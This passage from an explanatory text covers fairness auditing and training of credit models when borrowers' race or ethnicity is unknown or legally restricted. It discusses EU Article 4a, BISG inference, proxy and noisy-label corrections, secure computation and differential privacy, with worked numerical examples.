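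All of these organisations may process the data only as far as is "strictly necessary". In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to keep that standard, the National Law Review reported. The final agreement reinstated it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The EU also sets six conditions, all of which must be met.

| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for a lender training with ethnicity |
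|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It must show why it needs borrowers' real ethnicity |
| (b) Technical limits on re-use, and up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation | It must keep ethnicity separate from names and out of other projects |
| (c) Strict controls and documentation of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may handle the data |
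| (d) No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | It cannot pool the data with other lenders |
| (e) Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It may need to collect the data again for its next model |
| (f) A record of why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | It must be able to defend its decision in writing |

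Requiring deletion causes problems for this kind of training. A rule that met its cap on last year's applicants may exceed it on this year's, and the lender cannot check this without data on ethnicity. It is also hard to say when the bias "has been corrected" if the lender retrains the model every month.

The permission already applies, but the duty to examine high-risk credit and hiring systems for bias does not start until 2 December 2027. Article 4a does not impose this duty on the other organisations it covers.

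A separate proposal would amend the GDPR itself. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that EU governments agreed on 21 October 2026 on a position that would make personal data more available for AI training. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Inferring race from surname and address

US lenders that cannot ask about race often estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues at the RAND Corporation published in 2009. It starts with the racial make-up of people with a given surname, from census tables, and updates this using the applicant's address. For race *r*, surname *s* and neighbourhood *g*,

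$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r'\mid s)\,P(g\mid r')}.$$

Suppose there are only two groups, and 30% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 70% are white. Of every 10,000 Black people in the country, 8 live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with 2 of every 10,000 white people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 for Black and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for white, so the probability that the applicant is Black rises from 30%, based on surname alone, to 2.4/3.8, or 63%.

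The formula assumes that, within each race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. This fails if, for example, Black people with a particular surname are more likely than other Black people to live in mostly white areas.

Regulators have relied on BISG too. In 2013, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department used it to allege that Ally Financial's car loans cost minority borrowers more, and the company settled for $98 million. A 2014 study for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, tested the method on mortgage applicants whose race was known. With a cut-off of 80% probability, BISG identified fewer than a quarter of the African American applicants.

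Inferring the attribute also gives the lender less legal protection than asking applicants for it. Under Regulation B, a statistical analysis of existing loan files is not a self-test, so its results do not get the confidentiality that a self-test's results get.

### How wrong groups distort a measured gap

The lender in the earlier example has 100 applicants in group a and 100 in group b. Its most accurate rule approves everyone with a good credit history, which is 70% of group a and 40% of group b. Suppose the lender has no record of which group each applicant belongs to, but knows that 80% of group a live in the west district and 80% of group b live in the east, whatever their credit history.

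Of the 100 people in the west, 80 belong to group a and 20 to group b. The lender approves 56 of those in group a and 8 of those in group b. If it assigns everyone in the west to group a, it measures an approval rate of 64% for that group. The corresponding rate in the east is 46%, so the lender measures a gap of 18 points instead of the actual 30.

Assigning people to groups can also exaggerate a gap. If the lender approved everyone in the west and nobody in the east, it would measure a gap of 100 points, although the true gap would be 60, because the decision depends on the same feature as the guess.

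The lender could instead count each person in the west as 80% of a member of group a and 20% of a member of group b. Or it could scale up the gap between the assigned groups. 80% of one assigned group and 20% of the other really belong to group a. If the gap is unrelated to district, this mixing reduces it to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its true size, so the lender would divide the measured gap by 0.6.

| Rule | True gap | Assigning the likelier group | Weighting by probability | Dividing the assigned gap by 0.6 |
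|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve good histories | 30 points | 18 | 11 | 30 |
| Approve the west district | 60 points | 100 | 60 | 167 |

Weighting is exact when the decision depends only on the information the lender used for the guess, and dividing is exact when the decision is unrelated to the guess within each group. Real credit decisions usually fall somewhere between the two. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Jiahao Chen, Nathan Kallus and colleagues (2019) used location as a proxy for race in US mortgage applications. Weighting tended to understate the gap, while assigning people to groups generally overstated it, by an amount that depended heavily on the cut-off.

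### Bounds from a small labelled subset

Elzayn, Black and colleagues show how to turn these two imperfect estimates into bounds using a few people whose group is known. The true gap lies between the weighted estimate and the scaled one if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same estimated probability of being in the favoured group, actual members must be approved at least as often as others on average. Second, within each true group, approvals must not tend to fall as that estimated probability rises. Both rules in the table meet these conditions.

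A lender can check the conditions on a small subset of borrowers whose groups it knows, if those borrowers resemble the rest. On voting data, the resulting bounds were up to 5.5 times tighter than those of earlier methods. Elzayn and colleagues also use the upper estimate as a constraint in training.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023) applied such estimates to US tax returns, which do not record race. It concluded that the tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a wide range but a large disparity even at the low end.

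### Training with noisy groups

If the lender knows how often its group labels are wrong, it may only have to tighten its cap. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, let α be the share of people labelled as group a who belong to group b, and β the share with the opposite error. If errors are unrelated to the features within each group, then under demographic parity

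$$\text{measured gap}=(1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gap}.$$

With α = β = 0.2, a true cap of 10 points becomes a measured cap of 6. The lender can use the measured cap in the reductions approach and, with enough data, get the same best rule as before, with an error rate of 35.5%. However, converting the measured gap into a true gap also increases the sampling noise, so the lender needs nearly three times as many records for the same precision.

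The assumption about errors often fails with inferred race. Errors in BISG depend on address, which is related to income and house prices, and a credit rule may use both. The lender must also know α and β. If it believed both were 0.1 when they were 0.2, it would set the measured cap at 8 points and allow a true gap of 13.

Robust optimization requires less knowledge of the errors. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Serena Wang, Wenshuo Guo and colleagues, 2020) requires the rule to meet its constraints for every possible true group that is close enough to the noisy one. In the lender's case, up to 20% of the people in each assigned group could be wrongly assigned, in the least favourable way. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 points, a rule based on credit history that approves all good histories would have to approve about 83% of poor ones, instead of two thirds.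 Its error rate would be 37.4%, and its true gap only about 5 points. In the paper's experiments, the robust methods came closer to fairness for the true groups than training on the noisy groups did, but had higher error.

Someone who has data on the protected attribute can also build a proxy for a lender who doesn't. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, show that the proxy only has to give the right group averages for every rule the lender might consider, even if it predicts individuals' attributes poorly.

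For rules based on credit history alone, a suitable proxy gives everyone with a good history a 64% chance of being in group a and everyone with a poor history a 33% chance, which are the true shares (70 of 110 and 30 of 90). Guessing individuals' groups from this proxy is right for only 65% of applicants, but weighting by it gives exactly the right gap for every such rule, including the 30-point gap for "approve good histories only".

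The guarantee holds only for rules in the agreed family. If the lender later added district to its features and approved only applicants from the west, the same proxy would show a gap of about 5 points instead of 60. The guarantee also requires that the lender's applicants resemble the people the proxy was trained on.

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) found that methods designed for noisy attributes, and methods that use no protected attribute even in training, can perform about as well as those that rely on accurate attributes. It also cautions that these methods need care in practice. A lender should still try to obtain a small sample with reliable group labels, because otherwise it cannot tell whether its assumptions hold.

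### Leaving the attribute with another organisation

A lender might never need to hold the protected attribute. Veale and Binns (2017), in *Fairer machine learning in the real world*, proposed that a trusted third party could store it and help the lender detect and correct disparities. Kilbertus, Gascón and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Justice*, removed the need to trust any single party by using secure multiparty computation, which lets organisations compute a joint result without sharing their data.

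Suppose three approved applicants have the group codes 1, 0 and 1. Each applicant picks two digits whose sum ends in their code, and sends one to the lender and the other to a regulator. The lender receives 7, 3 and 9, and the regulator receives 4, 7 and 2. Each set looks random by itself. The lender and regulator then exchange the last digits of their totals, which are 9 and 3. These add up to 12, which ends in 2, so both learn that two of the three applicants belong to group 1. Training requires more complicated calculations on the same kind of split data.

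This arrangement suits attribute-blind rules particularly well because, as Jagielski and colleagues point out, a secure computation may be practical to run once for training, but probably not for every later decision.

European law may limit which arrangements can be used. Having a third party store ethnicity for many lenders might conflict with Article 4a's ban on access by other parties. Splitting the data between parties is easier to defend, because no party can read anyone's ethnicity.

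The best-known practical uses measure disparities rather than train decision rules. In 2022, Meta announced that an outside company would collect Instagram users' race through a voluntary survey. Three universities and a technology firm would each hold part of every answer and combine the answers with encrypted predictions from Meta's models, so that Meta would see only totals. Airbnb has measured how often hosts accept guests of different perceived races, which an outside partner judged from names and profile photographs.

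### Private training

Secure computation hides the data during training but does not limit what the finished model reveals. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of a support vector machine, which stores some of its training examples. If race is one of the features, anyone with the model can read the race of the people in those examples. They add that a model can leak race even if it does not take race as an input.

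They therefore use differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two archives that differ only in one borrower's recorded group. A training algorithm *M* is ε-differentially private for the attribute if, for every set *S* of possible rules,

$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, changing one borrower's recorded race makes any given result at most about 11% more likely. A lender could still infer a borrower's race from their postcode, but the results reveal little about any one borrower's race beyond such general patterns.

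One of their algorithms is a private version of Hardt, Price and Srebro's correction. It adds random noise to the counts of people by decision, group and label before calculating the correction. The noise has little effect when the archive is large. Like the original, this version produces a rule that uses the protected attribute in prediction.

The other adapts the reductions approach and can return a blind rule. The player who sets the multipliers sees the gaps only with added noise, and the rule player chooses partly at random, with a preference for cheaper rules. For a family of *N* rules, *K* groups and *m* records, with $P_{\min}$ as the share of the smallest cell, the bounds under equalized odds are, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

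$$\text{added error}\lesssim\frac{B}{P_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{K\ln N}{m\varepsilon}},\qquad \text{gap}\lesssim\frac1B+\frac1{P_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{K\ln N}{m\varepsilon}}.$$

Here *B* is the limit on the multipliers. A lender could raise *B* to narrow the gap, but training would then take more rounds of the game. The extra rounds add computing time and, if training is private, also require more noise, which raises the bound on error.

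The trade-off is milder if the rule can use the attribute at prediction. For equal false positive rates, a weaker requirement than equalized odds, *K* then replaces *B* in the error bound and the 1/*B* term disappears from the gap, provided that the family includes certain rules that decide by group alone. A blind lender needs *B* = 20 to bring the 1/*B* term down to 5 percentage points. With two groups (*K* = 2), its error bound is then ten times as large as the aware lender's, and it would need about 100 times as many records to match it.

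Jagielski and colleagues also give evidence that blindness itself contributes to this difference. When a rule cannot use the attribute, changing one person's recorded group can change the lowest achievable error much more, and hiding a larger change takes more noise.

Borrowers can also randomize their own answers before anyone stores them. If each borrower reports the true group with probability 80% and the other group otherwise, the stored answers are differentially private with ε = ln 4, or about 1.4. The errors are independent of income, address and everything else, so the correction of Lamy and colleagues is valid by design, which is rarely the case when race is inferred.

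Meta has combined inferred race with differential privacy in a working system. After a 2022 settlement with the Justice Department over housing advertisements, it built software that compares the people who see an advertisement with the wider audience eligible to see it. The software estimates race with BISG, adds noise to the totals and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. The component that adjusts delivery does not receive any individual's estimated race.
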